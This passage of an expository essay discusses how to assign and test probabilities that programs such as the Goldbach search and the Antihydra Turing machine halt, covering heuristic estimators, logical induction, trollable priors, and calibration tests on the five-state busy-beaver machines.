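The figures of 1 and 10 percent are illustrations, but several kinds of evidence could improve on them. The most direct would come from testing whether the parities behave like fair coin tosses. In 2^38 fair tosses, the share of heads would typically be within one or two millionths of 1/2, so even a slight bias would show up. Brubaker reports that the even and odd counts are "pretty close to equal".

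A slight bias toward odd numbers wouldn't make Antihydra halt. If a share p of the numbers were odd, the root x in the formula would satisfy x² + x = p/(1 − p). Even with 60 percent odd numbers from now on, the chance of halting would be below 10^(−11,000,000,000). The counter drifts downward only if more than two-thirds of the numbers are odd. At 70 percent, it would lose 0.1 per round on average and reach −1 after about 1.4 trillion rounds, five times as many rounds as researchers have simulated. Tests on past rounds can't rule out a pattern that begins later, but the pattern would have to be very strong and last very long to make Antihydra halt.

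Number theory offers less help. After n rounds, h equals 1 plus the whole-number part of K × (3/2)^n, where K is a fixed constant, so the question is how often those whole-number parts are even. Hermann Weyl's work of 1916 implies that for almost every constant in place of K, half of the whole-number parts are even in the long run. But nobody knows how to prove this for the K that comes from starting at 8. BusyBeaverWiki links the question to Kurt Mahler's long-standing open problem about the fractional parts of such products. It also reports a proof that the parities don't form a Sturmian word, one of the simplest kinds of sequence that never settle into repetition.

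Proving that half of the numbers are even in the long run wouldn't be enough, either. The counter would then tend to infinity, but it could still reach −1 first. A proof would also need an explicit bound on how late that could happen, so that simulation could check every step up to the bound.

Antihydra also resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Brubaker writes that no known result connects the two problems directly, so solving one wouldn't automatically solve the other.

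### When heuristic arguments fail

We can also estimate w from how often heuristic arguments have failed in number theory. Christiano and colleagues discuss several cases that we can restate as programs.

A program that searches for two consecutive numbers above 2 that are both prime will run forever, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so if neighboring numbers were independent, there would be infinitely many such pairs and the program would halt with probability 1.

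The heuristic fails less obviously for a search for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³. If sums of two cubes hit other cubes at random, there should be about three solutions among numbers up to a million, and infinitely many in total. There are none up to a million, but the model gives that outcome a probability of about 5 percent, so it is not strong evidence against the model. The model fails because it ignores a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Mathematicians used this formula to show that every large solution must come from a smaller one. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that the search halts falls from 1 to 0.

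For fourth powers, the corrections are much smaller. Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8 percent chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution. Checking a small case lowers it to 2.3 percent, and allowing for common factors lowers it to 1.4 percent. Two further corrections raise it to 1.7 and then 2.2 percent. After checking a modest number of cases, they are 99.99 percent confident that there is no solution, which is true by Fermat's last theorem.

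A similar argument correctly predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has solutions, although Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it had none. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

In both failures, an exact algebraic rule relates events that the model treats as independent. Nobody has found such a rule for Antihydra. The cubes were also a borderline case, since the expected number of solutions grows extremely slowly, whereas Antihydra is very far from halting under the coin model. Both points suggest that w × r could be well below 0.001.

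But the record is too short to support a very small w. Suppose the heuristic argument had been right in a hundred settled cases much like Antihydra. The blending formula for small reference classes, with a broad rate of 0.5 that counts for two cases, would still give about a 1 percent chance of failure in the next case. Christiano and colleagues sampled a list of 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. This shows how widely the method applies, but we can't tell from it how often the method is right, because the problems are unsolved.

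### The Goldbach program again

Goldbach's conjecture also has strong heuristic support. If each number near n is prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others, an even number n should be the sum of two primes in about n/(2 (ln n)²) ways. For n = 10,000, this gives 59, but the true count is 127. Most of the gap comes from assuming independence. When p is odd, n − p is also odd, which doubles the chance that n − p is prime. Allowing for this raises the estimate to 118.

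For the first even number beyond the verified range, around 4 × 10^18, even the cruder estimate gives about 10^15 ways to write it as a sum of two primes. The chance that there are none is then roughly e^(−10^15), and it shrinks rapidly for larger numbers. Conway wrote that there had "never been any doubt" that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

The earlier credence of 0.05 that the Goldbach program halts took into account its long run and the lack of a proof, but not this argument. If we give the random model a 95 percent chance of being sound and keep the credence of 0.05 in case it isn't, the credence that the program halts falls to about 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. As with Antihydra, nearly all of this comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

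### Heuristic estimators

All of these arguments depend on someone's judgment about which correlations matter. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a program could make these judgments systematically. Their basic rule, the presumption of independence, is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y unless we know how X and Y are related.

They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator always gives a number and revises it as new arguments arrive. They want it to meet six conditions:

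- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
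- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator that met all six. Their best candidate keeps track of some correlations and assumes that the rest are zero, which can give impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z, and we haven't calculated the one for X and Z. If we set it to 0, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

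6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance gives 0.42, which is possible. Christiano and colleagues don't know an efficient way to make such repairs when more variables interact.

Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse when they are selective. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who wanted to mislead us about Antihydra could report only the rounds in which h was odd. We would have to consider how they chose those rounds, but an estimator that uses only the content of arguments can't do that.

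Christiano and colleagues also suspect that many true statements have no proof because they are true only by chance. Their example is the claim that, for a function f that outputs 0 or 1 with no apparent structure, more than 1 percent of the first N outputs are 1s for every N above 100. The claim is almost certainly true, but a proof would have to use some structure in f. Antihydra is very similar, since it runs forever if and only if at least a third of the numbers so far are even after every round. If Christiano and colleagues are right, provers would probably fail on Antihydra even if it never halts, so their failure is very weak evidence that it halts.

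### Work since 2022

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further condition, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. One attempt to define this precisely, called accuracy, had problems even with small, simple sets of arguments. According to *Research update*, a summary of the paper, its authors rejected that definition and left open what should replace it.

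The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes up the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If that is true, Antihydra can halt only because of some structure that we could in principle discover. The center proposed a precise version of the idea for reversible circuits, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* states a slightly weaker form. A random circuit would almost certainly have an input that ends in a certain number of zeros and gives an output that also ends in that many. Under this form of the conjecture, whenever a circuit has no such input, there is a short explanation that a fast program can check.

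By 2025, the Alignment Research Center had turned to the more concrete goal of predicting the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). It has since reported methods that compete with sampling on several problems involving averages of random products. These methods estimate averages over many inputs. For Antihydra, we can already calculate such an average over starting values, but we lack a justified estimate for the single run that starts from 8.

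### Whether a fixed sequence can have chances

Arithmetic determines all of Antihydra's numbers, so a 1/2 chance that one of them is even describes what someone can work out with limited computation, as it does for the digits of π. After 2^38 rounds, h has about 161 billion binary digits, which determine the parities of the next 161 billion numbers. Anyone with these digits and enough computing time can work out those parities and give each number a probability of 0 or 1 of being even. Someone who knows only the value of the counter cannot do better than 1/2.

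This reply justifies a credence of 1/2 only if the person can find no pattern that predicts the parities better. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their logical inductor learns the right frequency for sequences that are random in this sense. But good credences for individual parities don't determine the chance of a long run of mostly odd numbers. To estimate that chance, we also have to assume that the parities are close to independent over many billions of rounds.

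## Keeping credences consistent as reasoning continues

The variant of the Goldbach program that also accepts numbers with an odd count of prime factors can halt only if the original does, so a forecaster should consider the original at least as likely to halt. Suppose that in early 2026 a forecaster gave a credence of 0.05 that the original halts and 0.01 that the variant does. The proof in September that the variant runs forever ruled out the cases in which both halt, so by Bayes' theorem the credence for the original becomes (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.04.

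This update was easy because the forecaster knew how the two programs were related. Most relations between programs are unknown, and each new theorem could affect thousands of credences. We need a rule for the whole set of credences that works while new theorems are still being proved.

### Consistency as far as one has noticed

The early answers weakened the demand for coherence. I. J. Good proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners in 1950, according to Garrabrant and colleagues. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) discusses someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard probability theory requires this person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

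Hacking asks for coherence only over implications that the person has already noticed. The usual argument for full coherence is that a bookmaker can win money for certain from anyone who lacks it. But to profit from someone who thinks the variant is likelier to halt than the original, the bookmaker has to know that the original halts if the variant does. If the bettor doesn't know this, losing the bet shows ignorance of a theorem rather than irrationality.

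Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources restricts the claims as well. A reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences and has to respect an implication only if it has a proof made up of sentences in that set.

Philosophers still disagree about whether such limits belong in a theory of rationality. In a recent exchange described in Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Jennifer Carr argues that if a theory excuses some limits, such as a poor memory, but not others, such as a bias, the distinction can only be a convention. David Thorstad replies that the distinction is between the fixed features of a mind, such as the size of its working memory, and everything else. Lopez-Wild proposes that nobody is required to do what no Turing machine can do. Since no program can calculate fully coherent credences about computations, this would excuse everyone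 from full coherence. But the proposal deliberately ignores time and memory, so a method that took 10^100 years to produce each credence would still be acceptable.

None of these proposals gives a forecaster any reason to guess a connection before proving it.

### A prior over theories

In 2012, Abram Demski described a way to assign a starting probability to every sentence of a formal language. His method gives each sentence a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then draws sentences at random according to their weights and adds each one to a list unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The list grows into a complete theory, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears on the list.

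Finding a contradiction can take arbitrarily long, so a computer can't fully carry out the check. A simpler version looks only for contradictions that follow from the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". It never puts both "the variant halts" and "the variant doesn't halt" on a list. But it allows "the variant halts" next to "the original doesn't halt", unless the list already includes the theorem that if the variant halts, the original does too. A computer can calculate the resulting probabilities to any desired accuracy.

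The natural way to learn a theorem is then to apply Bayes' theorem, keeping only the lists that include it.

### How true theorems can mislead

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that, under this method of updating, someone who chooses which theorems to prove, and in what order, can drive the forecaster's credence in an unsettled claim as high or as low as they like without saying anything false. The result holds for any computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem a probability of 0.

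Let A be the claim that the Goldbach program halts, and suppose the forecaster's credence in A is 0.4. The troll looks for a theorem B to which the forecaster assigns probability at most 1/2 given A. The troll then proves "A implies B", which follows from B. This proof rules out the cases where A is true and B is false, which make up at least half of A's probability, but none of the cases where A is false. If B's probability given A is exactly 1/2, the credence in A falls from 0.4 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. Ten such theorems reduce it to less than 0.001.

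A suitable theorem always exists. If the credences are fractions that a program can calculate exactly, the troll can adapt the self-predicting program from the proof that no program can calculate coherent credences. The new version, D, calculates the forecaster's credence in "D outputs 0" given A, and outputs 1 if this credence is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Either "D outputs 0" or its negation is a theorem, and that theorem's probability given A is at most 1/2. The troll can use this theorem as B, then build a new D for the updated credences.

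To raise the credence in A, the troll picks a theorem B that the forecaster finds unlikely if A is false, and proves "not A implies B". The troll can alternate between the two methods to keep the credence swinging between values near 0 and near 1 until somebody settles A, or forever if nobody does.

The forecaster mistakenly treats a theorem that somebody selected as if it had turned up by chance, and heuristic estimators can do the same. Even without a troll, forecasters may mislead themselves by choosing which proofs to look for.

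### A repair

In January 2018, *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented a solution by Sam Eisenstat. The solution uses the simpler version of Demski's prior but treats the random list as the order in which theorems arrive. When the first theorem arrives, the forecaster keeps only the lists that begin with it, rather than every list that includes it. The second theorem to arrive must be second on the list, and so on.

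After any number of theorems, the next entry on the list is still a fresh draw. As long as the theorems so far don't settle A, the chance that A comes next is at least its weight, μ(A), and the same is true of "not A". So

μ(A) ≤ credence in A ≤ 1 − μ(not A).

If both weights are 0.001, for example, the credence stays between 0.001 and 0.999 unless the theorems settle the claim. Eisenstat also showed that the credences converge, and that their limits depend only on which theorems eventually arrive, not on their order.

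The method assumes that theorems arrive like random draws, which isn't how people or provers find them. The guaranteed range is also so wide that a forecaster could stay within it and still do badly on claims that take a long time to prove, where forecasts are most useful.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a test of how good credences are before a proof arrives. It uses the numbers

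3↑3 = 27, 3↑↑3 = 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3, …

The third is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. But all of these numbers are powers of 3, and the share of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 tends to log10 2, or about 0.301, an example of Benford's law. Without a better way to predict the digits, 0.301 is therefore the sensible credence that one of these huge numbers begins with a 1. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its credences approach this value along the sequence and it calculates each one within a set time limit.

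An algorithm could pass the original test by having 0.301 written into its code. The generalized test prevents this by requiring the right frequency on every sequence that no fast program can distinguish from tosses of a biased coin. The paper describes an algorithm that passes the generalized test by, in effect, automating the choice of a reference class. For each candidate probability, the algorithm uses short programs to pick out groups of similar sentences and checks how often the settled sentences in each group were true. It favors groups with short descriptions and rejects a candidate probability if the observed frequencies differ from it by much more than chance would explain.

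The first digits of these numbers count as such a sequence only if they have no pattern that a fast program could use, and nobody has proved that they have none. The paper also left open whether an algorithm that passes the generalized test could settle on coherent credences in claims that can't be proved or refuted. A year later, *Logical Induction* described an algorithm that learns frequencies of this kind and whose credences are coherent in the limit.

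### Prices, traders and exploitation

Logical induction treats credences as prices in a market. Its definition has four parts:

- A deductive process publishes theorems day by day. D_n is the finite set published by day n, such as everything that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove in at most n characters.
- P_n(φ) is the price on day n of a share that pays $1 if the claim φ is true. It is also the forecaster's credence in φ.
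- A trader is a program that writes an order for each day, within a time that is at most some polynomial in n. The order can depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a sudden jump in the number of shares.
- A world assigns "true" or "false" to every claim. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with D_n and respects "and", "or" and "not".

A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

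Suppose the price of "the variant halts" is 3 cents and the price of "the original halts" is 2 cents. These prices are incoherent, and a trader can take advantage by selling one share in the variant and buying one in the original. This brings in 1 cent, and the trade is then worth the following:

| World | Value of the trade |
|---|---|
| Neither program halts | $0.01 |
| Only the original halts | $1.01 |
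| Both halt | $0.01 |
| Only the variant halts | −$0.99 |

Once D_n includes the theorem that the original halts if the variant does, the last world is no longer plausible. The trader then gains at least 1 cent whatever happens. If the prices never change and the trader repeats the trade every day, its worst-case profit grows without limit.

The trader can start before the theorem is proved. If it starts trading on day 1 and the theorem is proved on day 1,000, its holdings are never worth less than −$990 in a plausible world, and from day 1,000 on they are worth at least 1 cent for each day of trading. This still counts as exploitation, so a logical inductor can't leave such a gap open forever. Hacking's rule applies only to connections that somebody has noticed, whereas the logical induction criterion also pushes prices toward consistency with connections nobody has proved yet.

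### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one and then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

The logical induction algorithm adds one trader from a list each day and gives later traders smaller weights, so they start with less influence. Each trader also has a budget, and the algorithm scales down any order that could exceed it in a plausible world. Profits add to the budget, so successful traders can place larger orders and move prices further.

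Suppose a single claim has price p. One trader, with weight 1/2, orders 10 × (0.3 − p) shares, and another, with weight 1/4, orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares, where a negative order means selling. At a price of 0.4, the first trader's weighted order is to sell half a share and the second's is to buy half a share. The orders cancel, so 0.4 is the price.

With many claims, an order for one can depend on the prices of others. To show that suitable prices still exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that raises the price of every claim the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every claim it would sell, while keeping prices between $0 and $1. Because orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit.

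The computer then tries sets of fractions as prices until it finds a set at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The combined trader's total gain is therefore at most $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

### What a logical inductor learns about halting

Three theorems in *Logical Induction* concern programs that arrive in an efficiently generated sequence, meaning that a fast program can write out the nth program and its input. The programs themselves can take arbitrarily long to run. As n grows:

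1. If program m_n halts on input x_n for every n, then P_n("m_n halts on x_n") → 1.
2. If the theory proves for every n that program q_n never halts on input y_n, then P_n("q_n halts on y_n") → 0.
3. If program q_n never halts on input y_n for any n, whether or not the theory can prove it, then P_n("q_n halts on y_n within f(n) steps") → 0 for every computable function f.

A trading argument shows why the first theorem is true. Suppose the price of "m_n halts on x_n" were below 0.9 on day n for infinitely many n. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the program to halt, collect $1, and repeat. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than $1, so it would exploit the market.

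A forecaster could satisfy the first theorem alone by giving every program a credence of 1, but the second theorem rules this out. A logical inductor satisfies both by day n, even if the run or proof that settles the nth program takes vastly longer.

The third theorem also applies to a single program repeated every day. If the Goldbach program runs forever, the inductor's credence on day n that it halts within 10↑↑n steps tends to 0. The theorem covers only sequences in which no program ever halts, so it is consistent with the earlier result that any computable schedule for lowering credences becomes overconfident on an optimal machine. That result is about programs in general, including those that halt extremely late. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Calude and Stay as support for the same intuition, but the theorem doesn't depend on their work.

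Many sequences include both halting and non-halting programs. Suppose the nth program calculates the first digit of the nth number in the Benford test, then halts if the digit is 1 and enters an endless loop otherwise. A theorem on pseudorandom frequencies covers such cases. It requires that each claim can be proved or refuted, and that the share of true claims tends to p, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite selection from it that a fast program can make using the market's prices. Then

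P_n(φ_n) → p.

If the digits have no usable pattern, the credence that the nth program halts tends to 0.301. A forecaster who uses the halting rate of a reference class is doing the same thing, and this is the best available method when the theorem's condition holds. If a fast program could pick out a group in which 60 percent of the programs halt, the sequence would not be pseudorandom, and 0.301 would be the wrong credence for that group.

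The inductor also learns relations between programs. Suppose that programs arrive in groups of seven, and the theory can prove that exactly three in each group halt. The seven credences in a group will come to add up to about 3 long before anyone knows which three programs halt.

### A credence that never reaches zero

If the Goldbach program runs forever but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does, the credence that a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic assigns to halting converges to a value above 0. This follows from the non-dogmatism theorem, which states that if the theory can't refute a claim, the inductor's credence in that claim has a limit above 0.

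The proof uses a trader with $1. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time, so it never spends more than $1 in total. If the price tended to 0, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in a world that no theorem ever rules out, and would therefore exploit the market.

Such a world can remain plausible even if the program never halts, because the axioms of Peano arithmetic don't fully determine what a number is. They are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures that include non-standard numbers, which are greater than all the ordinary ones. If the axioms can't prove that the program runs forever, then in one of these structures it "halts" after a non-standard number of steps. Running the program rules out each ordinary halting time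 in turn, so in the limit the inductor gives all of them a credence of 0, and its remaining credence in halting is all for non-standard times.

Critics can reply that halting at a non-standard time isn't halting at all, because the program doesn't stop after any finite number of steps. A trader who sold one share in "the program halts" every day at 2 cents would collect $20 in 1,000 days and would never have to pay anyone. The criterion doesn't count this as exploitation, because in the worlds where the program halts at a non-standard time, the trader's holdings are worth −$980 by then and lose more value with each sale.

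Defenders value openness to new axioms. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that a search for a contradiction in its own axioms runs forever, but standard set theory can. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic can add "this search runs forever" as an axiom by conditioning on it, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is a logical inductor for the stronger theory. Adding this true axiom requires a positive credence that the search runs forever, but not a positive credence that it halts. The latter lets the inductor add the opposite axiom, which is consistent with Peano arithmetic but false. The theorems of Peano arithmetic never favor one axiom over the other, so an inductor given only those theorems has no basis for excluding either.

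*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) lists desirable properties for probabilities and proves that probabilities with all of them exist. One property, the Gaifman condition, rules out a permanent credence in halting for a program that never halts. But Sawin and Demski's work showed that no computer can approximate probabilities with all of these properties. Logical induction avoids this problem, but it remains permanently wrong about some programs that run forever.

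The error may be tiny. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting credence in a claim that the theory can't refute is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs the claim and C is a positive constant. If κ is 3,484, the length of the Goldbach program on one natural machine, this lower bound is about C × 10^(−1,049), but the actual credence could be much higher.

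The dispute makes no difference in the long run for a bet with a deadline, because the third halting theorem covers every computable deadline. A stronger theory also removes the error for any program it can prove runs forever, though it can't prove this for every program that runs forever.

### Slow learning, bad days and cost

All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually, and there is no general formula for how long a user must wait. Suppose we could calculate, for any claim and any margin, a day after which the claim's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the claim were provable. We could then decide whether any claim is provable, which no algorithm can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price is more than that margin below $1. If the claim has a proof, the first search succeeds. If it doesn't,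 non-dogmatism keeps the price's limit below $1, so the second search succeeds for some margin.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this limitation applies to every logical inductor, so a better algorithm can't avoid it. But the limitation doesn't rule out useful time limits for particular kinds of claims. They leave the tradeoff between running time and learning speed as an open problem.

The criterion also allows absurd credences on any finite number of days. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that the inductor always corrects such errors eventually. That is little help to someone who has to bet today, because satisfying the criterion is no evidence that today's credences are any good.

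Two logical inductors can also disagree, because their prices depend on the order in which each algorithm lists its traders. For a program that can't be proved to run forever, the difference can persist in the limit. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) develops a different model of fair bets on unproved mathematics and also concludes that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

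The algorithm also needs an enormous amount of computation. To test one set of prices, it checks the combined trader's gains under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the claims that trader trades. With 100 claims, that is about 10^30 assignments, and the algorithm may have to test a huge number of price sets each day. It has no way to focus its effort on one question, such as whether the Goldbach program halts.

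Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. That theory requires considering every computable hypothesis, which no computer can do, but practical methods that combine many predictors share its basic idea. They suggest a similar approach of choosing a narrow subject, using only very fast traders, and finding approximately stable prices with standard optimization methods. In 2016, they left open the empirical question of whether such a system would learn logical patterns well.

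## Checking whether the credences are calibrated

Since a logical inductor can satisfy its criterion and still give absurd credences today, we have to judge a forecaster by its record. We write down each credence before anyone knows the answer, group the forecasts by stated probability, and compare each group's credence with the share of its programs that halted. Suppose a forecaster has rated 100 programs, and we later learn what all of them do:

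| Credence | Programs | Halted | Share that halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 |

This reliability table shows that the forecaster's credences were too low in the middle group and too high in the last one. Neither error shows in the totals, because the average credence was 0.43 and 43 of the 100 programs halted. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is 0.06 here. It is the average absolute gap between a group's mean credence and the fraction of its programs that halted, with each group weighted by its number of programs.

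Chance could explain gaps of this size. If the 30 programs given a credence of 0.9 were independent and that credence was exactly right, there would still be about a 7 percent chance that 24 or fewer of them halt.

### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the credences. The logarithmic score is −ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

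Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If we believe that a program halts with probability p but state q, our expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q = p.

The forecaster in the table has a Brier score of 0.165. Only 0.006 of this comes from miscalibration, and the rest comes from not knowing which programs in each group would halt. A rival who gave every program a credence of 0.43 would be perfectly calibrated but have a worse Brier score, 0.245. The rival's logarithmic score would also be worse, at 0.68 compared with 0.51, but the rival would have the better expected calibration error, 0. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a language model can also get an expected calibration error of 0 by always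 stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

The two rules differ most on near-certain forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives a program a 0.01 chance of halting, another gives it one in a million, and it halts. Their penalties are 0.98 and 1.00 under the Brier rule, but 4.6 and 13.8 under the logarithmic rule. If Antihydra halted, the logarithmic penalty for using the coin model's figure would be more than 64 billion. The logarithmic rule is therefore better at exposing extreme overconfidence about halting, but it lets a single bad forecast outweigh everything else in the record.

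### The cases that stay open

We rarely learn what every program does. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 programs a 0.3 probability of halting. By the end of the test, 30 have halted, provers have shown that 50 never will, and 20 are still open. Among the 80 settled programs, 37.5 percent halted, so the forecaster's credences look too low. But the forecaster is perfectly calibrated if none of the open programs ever halts, because the true rate is then 30 percent. The rate could be as high as 50 percent if all of them halt.

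Let a be the share of halting programs that halt before the test ends, and b the share of endless programs that someone proves endless. If the true halting rate is h, then

share of settled programs that halt = h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × b).

The halting rate among settled cases equals the true rate h only if the share of halting programs settled by running them (a) equals the share of non-halting programs settled by proof (b), leaving aside classes in which every program halts or none does. If h is 30 percent in the example, a is 1 and b is 0.71, so the settled cases overstate the rate. If h is 50 percent, a is 0.6 and b is 1, so they understate it. The direction of the bias depends on whether a or b is larger, which we can't tell from the settled cases alone.

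Dropping the open cases also rewards the wrong forecasts, because a proper scoring rule then favors the probability that a program halts given that somebody settles it. In the example, a forecaster who said 0.375 for every program would score slightly better on the settled cases than one who said 0.3, even if 0.3 were exactly right for the whole group.

Predictions that something will never be proved are an extreme case. Blanchard and colleagues, who proved Allen Brady's prediction about BB(5) wrong, jokingly predict in turn that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). We can settle such a prediction only if it fails, so every settled one will be wrong, however good the forecasters are.

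### Repairing the test

One way to check calibration is to ask whether each program halts within a stated number of steps. Running the program for that many steps settles the question, but takes computing time. The limit must be more steps than the forecaster can run, or the forecaster will simply run the program. If a forecaster gives 0.05 to halting within 10^12 steps and 0.2 to halting later, this test checks only the 0.05.

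We can also keep the original question and report bounds. In the example, the halting rate is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the Brier score is between 0.21 and 0.29. These bounds are wide, but we can still use them to identify some bad forecasts. For example, a credence of 0.6 for every program would be too high on average, whatever the open programs do. However, the bounds on the halting rate differ by the share of open cases, so for the six-state holdouts, which are all still open, they are 0 and 1.

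A third option is to test forecasters on a class in which it is known whether every program halts. Such classes consist of easier programs, so calibration may not carry over to harder ones. In arithmetic, for example, the 2026 study *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that one measure of confidence for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an expected calibration error of 0.05 on a set of school word problems and 0.46 on a harder set.

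### The five-state machines as a test set

The 181,385,789 five-state machines in the BB(5) proof are the largest class of this kind. Blanchard and colleagues published the whole list, with each machine's status and the method that settled it. A tester could draw machines at random, show a forecaster their instruction tables, and ask how likely each one is to halt.

The tester would have to hide several clues besides the status and the method:

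- By convention, a missing instruction appears as "1RZ" if the machine is known to reach it, and otherwise usually as "---". The tester should use one symbol for both.
- In the tree that generated the list, only machines that halt have descendants, so anyone who sees a machine's descendants knows that it halts.
- A language model may have seen the list in training. Renaming the states other than the starting state and swapping left and right gives up to 48 versions of each machine, but a forecaster with internet access could undo the disguise and look up the answer.

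The tester also has to limit the forecaster's computation, because anyone who can run a machine for BB(5) steps doesn't need to forecast. Of the machines that halt, 99.97 percent do so within 130 steps, so a random sample would mostly test whether the forecaster can follow a machine for that long. The first stage of the proof runs each machine for 130 steps and looks for loops, which leaves 6,067,526 machines. Of these, 12,459 halt, or 0.2 percent. A sample of 100,000 from this group would contain about 205 halting machines, give or take 14, which is enough to distinguish a credence of 0.002 from one of 0.003.

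If the tester adds halting machines to balance the sample, the forecaster has to know what proportion of the sample halts. Otherwise, someone who correctly gives such machines a 0.002 credence of halting will look badly miscalibrated.

No five-state machine is a Cryptid, which Blanchard and colleagues call surprising and lucky. A good result on this test would therefore be little evidence about the reliability of heuristic arguments like the one for Antihydra.

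Near-duplicates are another problem. The list leaves out mirror images and renamed copies, but many of its machines differ in only one entry and behave identically until they reach it. Others start by writing a 0 and, after a few steps, behave just like a listed machine that starts by writing a 1. A forecaster who is wrong about one such machine will probably be wrong about its near-duplicates too. If 10,000 test machines came in groups of 12 with the same outcome and the same credence, they would provide only as much information as about 833 independent machines, and chance errors would be about 3.5 times as large.

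A random draw from the whole list mostly avoids this. Even if every machine had 11 near-duplicates, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about three matching pairs, while a sample of consecutive entries would contain far more. Small classes are also vulnerable to near-duplicates. More than half of the six-state holdouts drop out if equivalent machines count once, and BusyBeaverWiki lists one family of 16 related machines that all probviously halt. If a forecaster practices on part of a list, the tester should assign each branch of the tree entirely to the practice set or entirely to the test set, so that no test machine has a near-duplicate in the practice set.

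### Right credences that look wrong

Correlated questions can make even a good reasoner look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example, which we restate here in terms of programs. The programs arrive in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All programs in a cluster calculate the same digit of π, then halt if it is even and loop forever if it is odd. The digits are too far out for anyone to predict, so the right credence that each program halts is 0.5.

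Each cluster makes up slightly more than 90 percent of all the programs up to its end. If the cluster's digit is even, more than 90 percent of the programs up to that point halt, and if it is odd, fewer than 10 percent do. The share that halts keeps swinging between these extremes, and the reasoner looks calibrated only when that share passes through one half.

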